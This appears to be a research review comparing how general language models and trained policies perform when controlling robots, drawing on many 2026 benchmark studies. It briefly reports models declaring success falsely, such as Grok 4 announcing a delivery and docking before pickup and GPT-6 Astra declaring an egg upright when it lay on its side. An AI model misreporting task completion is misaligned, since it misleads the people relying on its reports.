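A general-purpose model can also control a robot directly by repeatedly choosing where the hand should go next, without first writing a program or using a trained robot policy. In Anthropic's July 2026 study, the best model succeeded in only 11 of 200 attempts at simulated arm tasks this way. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does much better, so comparing it with older models gives some idea of how much general progress in AI improves robot movement.

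### One turn of the loop

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected language models to a simulated two-armed robot. At the start of each turn, the model receives three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also receives the joint angles and seven numbers for each hand, which give its position (three numbers), its orientation (three) and how far the gripper is open (one). The model gets no depth readings or object positions.

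The model returns new values for any of the 14 numbers, plus a short note describing the scene and the reason for the move. To reach for a pair of scissors, for example, it might change only the right hand's position. Fixed software then plans a path for the joints and sends it to the robot at 25 commands a second. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model gets an error message. Otherwise, the next turn begins with new images and a measurement of how far the hand stopped from its target, such as 20 millimetres.

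The software offers no commands like "grasp" or "place", because those would do part of the task for the model. The model therefore has to perceive, plan and choose movements itself, leaving only motor control to other software. The model gets at most 100 turns per attempt.

The feedback lets a model correct errors it couldn't have foreseen. Zhang and colleagues tested this by interfering with eight pick-up scenes that GPT-6 Astra had already solved. With every image upside down, the model solved all eight. When the software shifted each movement by a random distance, 10 centimetres on average, the model solved three. With the coordinate axes reversed, it solved four, and in one of those runs it worked out from the wrist camera that it had confused forwards with backwards. Eight attempts per condition are too few to estimate success rates reliably, but a fixed sequence of movements would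 rarely succeed with errors of 10 centimetres.

### The RoboDojo results

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with a public leaderboard of 40 trained policies. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each task, 2,100 in total. It succeeded in 22.48% of them, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best policy on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, reached 0.88% with the same interface, so the interface's fixed software can't explain GPT-6 Astra's result.

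The language models had an advantage over the policies because they received, with each instruction, a written recipe that described the task and how the benchmark scores it, though not which movements to make. The team took the policies' results from the leaderboard and didn't rerun the policies with the same text.

The average also hides a very uneven profile.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy in that group |
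|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |

DM0.5 beats GPT-6 Astra in three of the five groups. Without the open-ended tasks, it would also win overall, by 23.7% to 20.4%. The differences are larger on individual tasks.

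| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange numbers to make the largest one | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Complete an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0.0% | 58.7% |

GPT-6 Astra certainly knows how to play tic-tac-toe, so its score of zero almost certainly comes from trouble handling the pieces. But whether a task needs thought or movement only partly explains where it wins and loses. It did well at pushing the T-shaped block, which is mostly a matter of movement, and it earned a higher partial-credit score for folding clothes than any of the four leading policies.

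A weakness in the trained policies probably explains part of the gap on open-ended tasks. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same simulated scenes with instructions that named a different object each time. Ten policies went for the right object under every instruction in only 3.9% of scenes. Choosing at random would have achieved 16%, and a GPT-6 agent achieved 88%. Most of the policies could do the movements, but their training tasks had never required them to use the instruction to choose between objects. They tended to pick whichever object the demonstrations had handled first.

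For these policies, then, understanding the request was a bigger obstacle than moving the arm.

### Simple goals, hard movements

RoboDojo varies the goal and the movement together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Zhou and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with simple goals and hard movements. Its 36 scenes use familiar objects and plain instructions. In one type of task, the robot must turn a long bar while carrying it through a narrow opening. In another, it must stand a book upright in a narrow slot. In a third, it must grasp a mango across its shorter side and carry it past a vase.

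GPT-6 Astra completed 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1%) and failed every scene in seven of the nine task types. In the same study, it reached 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, the best result in the comparison.

Comparing 11.1% with 76.0% exaggerates the difference, though, because the model received demonstrations only for the RoboTwin 2.0 score. These combined video frames, written steps and recorded movements from another attempt at the task. With demonstrations, its success on LIBERO-GeoMotion rose to 50.0%, which is 26 percentage points below its RoboTwin 2.0 score. The team also designed LIBERO-GeoMotion around movements they had already seen the model get wrong. Without a trained policy's score for comparison, the 11.1% doesn't show that a trained policy would do better.

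The effect of the demonstrations is more informative than the low score. Using the same arm, GPT-6 Astra failed all four two-mug scenes without demonstrations and completed all four with demonstrations. For those scenes at least, it seems to have lacked a workable way to turn and place the mugs, which a recording could supply. It failed all four scenes that involved storing a package in a drawer, with or without demonstrations.

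On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell when Zhang and colleagues gave it one demonstration from a different layout of each task. It dropped from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was given as images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was given as a text description. The format may be part of the reason. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on five tasks, showing only the first and last frames cut success from 64% to 46%, while combining video frames, written steps and recorded movements raised it to 86%. The model may also have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout.

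### Evidence that general progress helps

Changing only the model raised the RoboDojo score from 0.88% to 22.48%. The simplest explanation is that whatever made GPT-6 Astra better in general also made it better at moving an arm. Outsiders can't fully check this because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that the training data included material related to the benchmark.

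Models from other companies have improved too. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control a pair of physical arms on six tasks. Among models released from July to October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. Part of the gain came from better aim. GPT-5.6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32–39% for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

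Another part looks much more like reasoning. The robot had to lift bowls by their walls, which were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl. The stronger models consistently lifted the bowl slightly to check, while the weaker ones often misread the gripper's signal and wasted turns regrasping a bowl they already held.

Direct control has also beaten trained policies in a case not obviously explained by help from a task recipe. According to *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 46.7% of trials, ahead of policies trained on 6,600 demonstrations from the same benchmark. The model and the policies received only colour images and the robot's joint readings.

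The trend may not continue at that pace. The highest score in Leet and colleagues' tests was 48.4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, only 0.13 points above Claude Opus 5.5. These scores include partial credit, and a score near 48% can double only once more. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model with a directly comparable result, scored 75.65% on ManipScope, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 76.35%, but took 285 seconds per attempt instead of 730. The speedup is useful because in an NVIDIA test cited by *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than the trained policy π0.5 but took about 285 times as long per call.

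But ManipScope mainly tests whether a robot follows instructions, so it could easily miss an improvement in precision. Playground's analysis did look at precision and found rapid gains over the same autumn.

### Evidence for a separate shortage

General progress has not improved every part of control equally. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, success on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks rose from 2.75% to 31%, while success on the precision tasks rose from 0% to 4%.

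Other models have the same profile. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on the RoboColiseum benchmark, using the same interface for all. The scores include partial credit.

| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 78% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 83% | 47% |
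| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 78% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86% | 69% | 39% |
| Four leading trained policies | 82–90% | 47–74% | 63–66% |

Every trained policy in the comparison beat every language model on the manipulation tasks, which include pouring, scooping and holding a pot with two hands. Dexterous hands widen the gap further, as the Galbot team's in-hand rotation tests suggested. On RoboCasa GR1, a benchmark with such hands, Zhou and colleagues measured 19% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5% for the best trained policy in their comparison.

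These results are good evidence that language models have a particular weakness when they control a robot directly, but weaker evidence that the models themselves are the cause.

### How much the interface hid

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-6 Astra and changed the software around it. They started from the interface in the RoboDojo evaluation and used 111 attempts across all 42 tasks. The scores again include partial credit.

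| Interface | Overall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 12.7 |
| Keeps every image from the attempt | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Also stops each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Also reports finger positions and forces | 39.8 | 19.7 |
| Also adds estimated depth images | 42.4 | 20.6 |
| Also lets the model run code, with no limit on turns | 50.3 | 29.1 |

The full set of changes raised the complete success rate from 22.5% to 43.3%. The precision score more than doubled, to slightly above the 28.3 scored by the best trained policy on the public leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of attempts, and the team ran each version only once, so a gap of a few points means little.

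The biggest gain in precision came from stopping movements early. The path-planning software occasionally swung the arm wildly, and in the original interface the swing finished before the model could see it. Some failures that looked like poor control by the model were therefore caused by the planner. Shorter movements also let the model correct its own aim sooner.

Depth helped mainly with grasping. In a subset of 42 attempts, the number of times the gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16, even though a network had estimated the depth images from colour, with errors of tens of centimetres. The estimates still put near and far surfaces in the right order, which was apparently enough. When the team allowed code, GPT-6 Astra used it almost entirely for geometry, converting pixels to positions much as the programs in *CaP-X* had to. In one attempt at inserting tubes, it placed all three.

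Memory improved too. The original interface dropped every image older than the last two turns, a serious handicap in a task that requires remembering where things were. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that, on a different benchmark of memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts when it controlled the robot directly. The best trained policy on the leaderboard reached 60.8%, and a system that used GPT-6 Astra only as a planner reached 79.1%.

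Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its precision score from 5.3 to 25.0, but at high effort the score fell to 17.2. Each level was run only once, so the drop could be due to chance.

The separate shortage is therefore smaller than the first RoboDojo results suggested. A good part of it came from missing information and from movements that ran too long without a new observation. The rest is still substantial, since more than half of the attempts failed even with the best interface.

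### The dispute over physical commonsense

When GPT-6 Astra reached for the next block in the tower task, it knocked over the blocks already standing. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like this to a lack of physical commonsense, an idea they take from the company Generalist. They mean an intuitive grasp of contact, force and collisions, roughly the ability to predict what a movement will do before making it.

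Research teams classify similar failures differently, as problems of reasoning or of control, and this affects whether motor control appears to be the limiting factor. *VICTR* (2026), which includes a small trial of GPT-6 Astra on a real robot, concludes that physical execution is the bottleneck. It counts as limits of fine control the trouble the model had choosing a grasp to suit an object's shape or a height that avoids a collision. Huang and colleagues also saw poor grasps but blame most failures on a limited understanding of how objects can be held and used. Wang, Dang and colleagues examined the 21 tasks that still scored below 50 on their best interface and found a plan that didn't suit the arm in eight, collisions in six and slipping grasps in six.

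One reason to call the problem reasoning is that verbal instructions can sometimes fix it. GPT-6 Astra approached a pot badly until Huang and colleagues told it how to grasp the handles. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model opened a drawer that then blocked its way to the bowl it needed next. Predicting that takes some knowledge of drawers, but the remedy is to reorder the steps, which is planning. Experience can also help. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra failed all nine attempts to pick up small objects with a real robot. It succeeded in eight of nine when it could consult a memory of earlier attempts, so it must already have been capable of the movements.

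The trained policies are the first reason to call the limiting factor control. One of them inserts tubes in 59.3% of attempts, and such policies can be very bad at following instructions, so they probably don't reason out in words what they know about tubes. Giving a model physical knowledge also doesn't always help. Wang, Dang and colleagues had a grasp-planning network mark good places to hold each object and showed the marks to GPT-6 Astra alongside the estimated depth. Its score didn't improve, and it closed the gripper on nothing about twice as often as with depth alone. The marks may simply have cluttered what the model saw.

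In a RoboDojo mahjong task, the robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row. One arm can't turn the tile far enough and still place it, so the task takes both arms. GPT-6 Astra never passed the tile to the other arm without a demonstration. When given one, it passed the tile but knocked over the row while pushing the tile into place. The first failure was in planning, and a single sentence of advice might have prevented it. The second looks like a control failure, because the model already had the right plan and a recording of how to carry it out.

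That suggests a practical division of physical commonsense into reasoning and control. Better reasoning should help when a model fails because it didn't foresee that one step would block the next. If the model knows what to do but still can't choose a push that leaves the row standing, the problem is control. The interface may also contribute to that second kind of failure, since GPT-6 Astra could set only the position and orientation of each hand and the opening of its gripper, and had no direct way to make a push gentler.

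## Where reasoning is the limit

A policy trained on similar movements might supply the careful push that GPT-6 Astra couldn't manage in the mahjong task. When the Galbot team had Astra supervise such a policy, they finished the task in two of five attempts, while Astra alone finished none. The supervision also helped the policy, often because Astra detected that the policy was reaching for the wrong object or had missed a grasp.

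### A language model supervising a policy

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* tests this kind of hybrid control on five sets of simulated tasks, with π0.5 as the policy. The table covers three of them. On RoboDojo, π0.5 proposes its next 50 movements, which cover two seconds. Astra then looks at the camera images and either lets the robot carry out up to 15 of these movements or substitutes up to five of its own. Then the cycle repeats. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, Astra can also rewrite π0.5's instruction to give it a smaller goal.

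| Tasks | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both | Attempts by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 15.67% | 26% | 48% | 50 |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% | 50 |
| RoboCasa, simple tasks from π0.5's training | 52% | 28% | 52% | 25 |
| RoboCasa, composite tasks from π0.5's training | 12% | 16% | 28% | 25 |
| RoboCasa, composite tasks new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% | 25 |

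On the RoboDojo tasks, Astra and the policy did better together than either did alone, with the policy supplying 85.6% of the steps. Together they folded clothes and put bottles in a bin in every attempt, whereas Astra alone succeeded in 40% and 20% of attempts, respectively. But Astra sorted objects correctly in all five attempts alone and in only three of five with the policy.

The new composite tasks provide the best evidence that understanding can be the limit. Astra sorted bottles for recycling in five of five attempts, while the policy did so in one. Both used the same arm and started from the same scenes. The policy could move well in these kitchens, since it beat Astra by 13 successes to 7 on the simple tasks it had trained on. Its ability to work out an unfamiliar job therefore limited it much more than its movements did.

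Each task had only five attempts, so one success changes a task's rate by 20 percentage points. The difference between 14 successes and 1 on the new composite tasks is too large to attribute to chance, although five tasks may not represent household work in general. Astra's lead over the pair on those tasks, 14 to 9, could easily be chance. Across all 75 RoboCasa scenes, there were 13 where only the pair succeeded and 9 where only Astra did. A split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if the two were equally good.

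The other comparisons are less even. The policy's RoboDojo score comes from published results, which the team reweighted to match its own tasks and scenes. The team also chose six of the ten tasks from the group where π0.5 does worst, which left a supervisor many failures to correct. On RoboLab, π0.5 had no training on the test tasks, and the rules allowed Astra repeat attempts.

### What the supervisor changed

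In the tests with dexterous hands, π0.5 alone averaged 44.2 points, Astra alone 16.6, and the two together 61.6. Astra took over for only 12% of the steps, most often after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement. For example, it turned the wrist towards an object that had moved, or went back to a part of the job that π0.5 had left unfinished. The score for storing mahjong tiles rose from 48 to 88, and the score for standing an egg upright from 6 to 38.

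Astra also judged when a step was complete. In another experiment, two robot hands had to stack discs on a peg, and five of ten trials succeeded. In one success, the policy was about to release a disc that was still above the stack. Astra postponed the release, lowered the disc until it touched the stack, and returned control to the policy, which opened the fingers and withdrew the hand.

Supervision sometimes made performance worse. In another disc trial, Astra's adjustments moved the disc away from the peg, and the robot recovered only after the policy took over again. On the RoboCasa task of setting up a mug at a coffee machine, π0.5 succeeded in three of five attempts alone but failed all five with Astra supervising. It also washed lettuce in two of five attempts alone but never did with Astra supervising. In one egg trial, Astra declared success while the egg was lying on its side.

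The language models that supervised MolmoAct in Anthropic's study had the same trouble. A supervisor needs to recognise when the policy cannot handle the situation and when to let it continue.

These experiments don't isolate reasoning, because Astra also made some of the movements. For example, it both decided that a disc was too high and lowered it. On RoboCasa, its rewritten instructions guided 73% of the policy's proposals, but it also supplied 45% of the steps itself. A better test would have limited Astra to setting goals and checking results while π0.5 made every movement, but no condition did this.

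### Passing the butter

A robot that only has to drive needs much less skill in movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, used such a robot to test language models on a delivery job. The robot's software made a map, avoided obstacles and drove to any point the model chose. The model could also turn the robot, take photographs and exchange messages with people. Three people did the same tasks with the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

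| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
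| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The other three models, Gemini ER 1.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, averaged between 7% and 27%. Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically for robots, but it did no better than the general Gemini model.

Many of the failures involved people. When the recipient wasn't at the place marked on the map, the robot had to notice and ask where they were, but no model did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then docked the robot six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it.

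Models also struggled to plan a route. The robot in this task could travel at most 4 metres per command, so they had to divide the journey into stages, but they kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, regardless of walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% result to luck, because failed moves happened to take the robot around a corner and within range of the kitchen.

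With five attempts per task, the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is much too wide to be due to chance. Some failures were also less serious than their scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag as the likely one, but turned too far while trying to get a closer look and got lost. Movement still caused problems even though the robot had wheels. During testing, one model drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and went over the edge.

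All six models date from 2025, and newer ones probably navigate better. In the Galbot team's navigation tests, GPT-6 Astra moved through simulated buildings in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees, with one forward-facing camera and no map. It followed written directions in 46 of 50 trials on one dataset and 39 of 50 on another. Given only the type of object to find, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials on one dataset and 28 of 50 on another. It stopped in the wrong place in 12 of the 22 failures on the harder object-search dataset and ran out of moves in the other ten.

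The team also measured how direct each successful route was. If the shortest route has length d and the robot travels a distance ℓ, the trial's efficiency is

d / max(d, ℓ).

Efficiency, worked out from the published averages, was about 0.84 in Astra's successful trials with directions, but only 0.40 and 0.53 in its successful searches. A robot can't plan the shortest route to an object whose location it doesn't know, so the lower figures don't necessarily reflect poor judgement about where to go. LightNav-0, a policy trained to navigate, was about as efficient in its successful searches (0.42 and 0.57) and succeeded less often.

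Better navigation doesn't show that newer models would notice a missing person or wait for a reply.

### What a request means and why a grasp failed

A test can remove the need for movement by asking questions about images of robots. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,092 such questions for *RoboBench*, mostly using recordings of real robots. They later tested newer models, bringing the total to 18, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

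| Type of question | Best model | GPT-5.4 without images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive the robot, objects and scene | 67.3% | 27.1% | 74.3% |
| Choose a contact point, path or base position | 85.7% | 25.6% | 82.6% |
| Write a plan for a long task | 79.3% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| Write a plan for an indirect request | 61.5% | 38.5% | 61.1% |
| Identify the fault in a plan | 80.7% | 32.6% | 80.7% |
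| Identify the fault in a movement | 43.7% | 11.9% | 47.3% |

The planning score for long tasks is hard to trust. GPT-5.4 scored 73.7% without seeing the scene and 70.9% with the image, both well above the human score. Plans had to use a fixed set of commands and reach the milestones in a reference plan, so the test may reward knowing the usual way to describe a chore. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could plan for a real kitchen, though a low score wouldn't prove that it couldn't.

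Luo and colleagues paired the same image and correct plan with both a direct request, such as asking for a drink, and an indirect one, such as "I'm thirsty". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.9% on direct requests and 61.4% on indirect ones, while people scored about 60% on both. The robot, the scene and the required steps were identical, so the drop must come from the model's difficulty in working out what the person wants. Having models first rewrite the request as an explicit goal did not reliably help.

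Even so, the best models fell only to the human level on these requests, and they also matched people at finding faults in plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than people on contact points, paths and base positions combined, but only because of its lead on base positions. Newer models have closed much of the gap on this benchmark, though unevenly. Gemini's combined score on those three tasks rose from 73.7% with 2.5 Pro to 85.7% with 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 scored 56.2% on perception, below the older GPT-5's 60.8%.

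Questions about movement faults were hard for all the models. A typical question is whether a gripper was in the wrong place or at the wrong angle, and answering it takes precise vision as well as knowledge of robots. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 25.2% of these questions correctly, while a small model trained for robotics scored 43.7%. Such low accuracy is a handicap for a supervisor, which must know what went wrong before it can choose a correction.

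### Choosing where to look

In *ESI-BENCH*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,081 questions that a model can't answer reliably from its first view of a simulated room, so it has to move around or handle objects. To find out whether a chestnut is inside a glass, for example, it could look from above, pick up the chestnut or tip the glass over. The model chooses high-level commands and the simulator performs them, so it needs no skill in walking or grasping. It can take up to 30 steps before answering.

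Exploring usually helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. They gained much less, and sometimes lost accuracy, when they instead received 30 images from a random route. But people explored far better than either model. They looked for views that could prove their first impression wrong, whereas the models tended to settle on an answer and look for support. In one case, a model had to decide whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It wrongly guessed cupboard, kept moving backwards and to the left, and grew more confident without ever seeking a view that could have corrected it.

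To find the cause of the errors, Hong and colleagues gave the models the images from a correct sequence of actions, and GPT-5's accuracy on questions about containers rose from 42.5% to 95.0%. They conclude that choosing actions is a bigger problem than perception for most tasks.

The 42.5% is hard to interpret because GPT-5 scored 45.0% from the first image alone. *Seeking in Space* (2026) objects that tests of active exploration seldom report both a score for guessing and a score with ideal information, which makes it hard to separate exploration from reasoning. Hong and colleagues' correct action sequences provide the ideal views, but the main results don't include a score for guessing. *ROAM-Bench* (2026) checks the evidence behind an answer as well as the outcome, so a lucky guess is easier to detect.

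### Is spatial judgement reasoning or perception?

Another experiment by Hong and colleagues helps separate the two. Gemini 3.1 explored as before but also received a description of the scene based on the simulator's exact geometry. Together with the run that supplied the right views, this provides two replacement tests, one for the choice of views and one for measurement.

| Type of question | Gemini 3.1 exploring | Given the right views | Exploring with exact geometry | People exploring |
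|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rigid container holds | 67.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 92.5% |
| Scenes with transparent materials | 52.3% | 88.0% | 60.4% | 93.6% |
| Counting partly hidden objects | 10.0% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| Geometric arrangement of objects | 27.5% | 44.6% | 88.0% | 74.3% |
| Spatial relations in mirrors | 44.2% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 84.1% |

The right views were enough to solve almost all of the container tasks, and exact geometry did not help. Gemini 3.1 could see what the container held once it had the right view, so its problem was choosing the action, which mostly takes reasoning.

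Failures on the questions about arrangement, such as whether three objects form an equilateral triangle, have a different cause. Gemini 3.1 scored below 50% even with the best views, but it did better than people when given exact geometry. It could evidently identify what the answer depended on but couldn't measure distances and angles well enough from images. This is a limit of perception, much like the one that coding agents no longer faced when given exact state.

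In counting, better views and exact geometry each raised the score by more than 50 points. With exact geometry, Gemini 3.1 scored 33.3% from its first view alone but 80.0% from 30 random views, almost as much as when it explored. It needed more than one view, but choosing the views well made little difference once the geometry was exact. The model failed on mirrors in every condition and sometimes reported objects in them that weren't there.

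The experiment could exaggerate the effect of good views. The correct sequence may include tipping out a glass, which nearly reveals the answer. Some categories are also small, and the counting results are consistent with a set of only 30 questions. But people explored without knowing the answer and scored 92.5% on containers, so it was possible to make the right choices.

This remedy works only with accurate geometry, and a planner given an inaccurate map can do worse than one with no map. When a neural network reconstructed the scene from images, Gemini 3.1's score from the first view on arrangement fell from 27.5% to 9.9%.

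Newer models haven't closed the gap on ESI-Bench. *Reflect After Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 56.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 54.7% on nine ESI-Bench tasks, and that they scored 10% and 5% on the hardest. These averages can't be compared directly with the table, and neither model is the newest from its company. *VABench* (2026), a separate test of robot control in which the model can move its camera, found the same difference between naming and judging. The best model located the target every time but judged spatial relations correctly 78.9% of the time.

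### The limit depends on the robot and the job

The RoboCasa results allow a rough test of replacing each system's weaker part. Pairing Astra with π0.5 gives the π0.5 policy better understanding and gives Astra trained movements.

| RoboCasa tasks | Gain for π0.5 from adding Astra | Gain for Astra from adding π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, from π0.5's training | 0 points | 24 points |
| Composite, from π0.5's training | 16 points | 12 points |
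| Composite, new to π0.5 | 32 points | −20 points |

On simple, familiar tasks, Astra needed help with movement, while the policy needed no help from Astra. On new composite tasks, the policy gained most from help with understanding, and Astra did better without the policy. The partners interfere with each other, so these figures don't measure the effect of a perfect replacement. Still, neither reasoning nor control is the bigger limit in all three rows.

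This explains how experiments can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. In *VICTR*, physical execution limited GPT-6 Astra, while in *ManipScope* trained policies often reached for the wrong object. A language model can have understanding that a trained policy does not have, but it lacks the policy's practised movements, as shown by the difference between them in turning objects in a hand.

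Giving the same models tools helps much more on some types of task than on others. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models access to more than 100 tools for jobs such as locating objects, tracking the state of a scene and planning, then reran them on the task sets from *EMBODIEDBENCH*. Success rose by an average of 31 percentage points on one set of household tasks and 36 points on navigation, but only 7 points on manipulation.

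In the household and navigation tasks, the simulator carried out each movement, so help with perception and planning could directly improve success rates. The tools raised the eight models' navigation scores from 35–62% to 80–85%, nearly eliminating the differences between models. Manipulation also required the models to choose the arm's movements, and the same kind of help improved results much less.

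Better visual and conceptual understanding in the underlying model may also improve the movement policy itself. Luo and colleagues turned several open models into robot policies with a small amount of extra training. On one simulated benchmark, models that had answered more questions about objects correctly also became better policies, with a correlation of 0.88. On another, policy performance correlated more strongly with the ability to pick contact points and paths, at 0.68. With so few models, these correlations are only suggestive, and a generally stronger model might do well both on the initial tests and as a robot policy for other reasons.

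Sharrock and colleagues report some of the strongest evidence for a reasoning limit, but they think movement limits most current demonstrations. They point out that Figure's *Helix* uses a language model with only 7 billion parameters for jobs such as unloading a dishwasher, so those jobs apparently don't need a better planner. They expect planning to matter more as robots gain the skills for more complicated work. But Figure may have chosen a small model because it answers faster, even if a larger one would plan better.

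## What real robots do reliably

Most of the comparisons so far were done in simulators or ran for only a few trials. A working robot repeats its job hundreds of times a day in an environment that can't be reset, so its failures better show what limits it in practice.

### Bringing back a beach ball

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) compares two randomly chosen teams of four, one with access to Claude and one without. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they connected their own computers to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser) and wrote a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to program it to find and fetch the ball by itself.

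The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where the other team believed some bad advice online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. By the end of the day, the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

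In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the programming tasks alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The times below cover the four tasks that both human teams had finished.

| Who programmed the robot | Time for four tasks | Total lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
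| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times faster than the better human team on these four tasks, and about 22 times faster counting a fifth task that only the team with Claude had finished. But all of them were programming tasks, such as reading the sensors, tracking the robot's position and detecting the ball. When fetching the ball, Opus 4.7 got the robot behind it and lined up to push it home, but didn't control the pushes well enough to get it there.

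A push sends the ball rolling, usually slightly off course. The robot must then locate the ball, work out how its last push caused the error, and adjust the next one. People using the handheld controller managed this after some practice, so the robot was physically capable of the task. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the sensors and commands were good enough too. Opus 4.7 lacked a good rule for choosing the next push based on the last error.

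Such a rule is part of low-level control, but a better programmer could write it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably write it too, with more time and supporting software. We can't tell from the failure whether Claude could control the legs, because none of the tasks required it to.

### A drone and a wall

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* splits a job into parts, which makes the cause of failure easier to find. A model has to write software that flies a small drone through an office, finds a particular person from a photograph and follows them. Andon Labs built a simulated test for each part, tested 15 models, and compared their results with those of reference software that its staff had written with help from coding agents.

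| Part of the job | What the software must do | Claude Fable 5, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles | About 47% of the way to the reference |
| Localize | Match the drone's view to a place on the map | Reached the reference |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it | Reached the reference |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video | Reached the reference |
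| Follow | Keep the person centred and at a steady distance | Reached the reference |

On the real drone, Fable 5's software detected and followed the person better than the reference software did, but it could not fly the drone from one room to another. Errors in its 3D model caused errors in its estimates of the drone's position, and then in its route. On one flight, the drone flew into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

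The limit here was perception, specifically measuring the shape of a building from video. Flight control was adequate, at least at slow speeds in a single office, and the drone's own software presumably kept it level. Walking robots had similar trouble with maps and corridors in *Claude plays robotics*.

Following a person requires constant correction, as fetching a ball does, yet Fable 5 did it well. That may be entirely because it is a newer model than Opus 4.7, but errors also have different effects in the two tasks. If a drone drifts left, the person is usually still in view and the mistake is visible in the next image. A bad push moves the ball, so the robot has to solve a new problem.

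The table's results are for Fable 5's best run out of ten. When Andon Labs averaged the runs, Fable 5 reached the reference on only three of the five parts. Averages, which better reflect what a drone's owner would experience, have lagged about six months behind the best runs.

### GPT-6 Astra on a real arm

Zhou and colleagues tested direct control on a real robot with two arms and parallel-jaw grippers. GPT-6 Astra made five attempts at each of five tasks without help, then five more after receiving one demonstration of a similar task. These October 2026 results include the block-and-cup trials described earlier.

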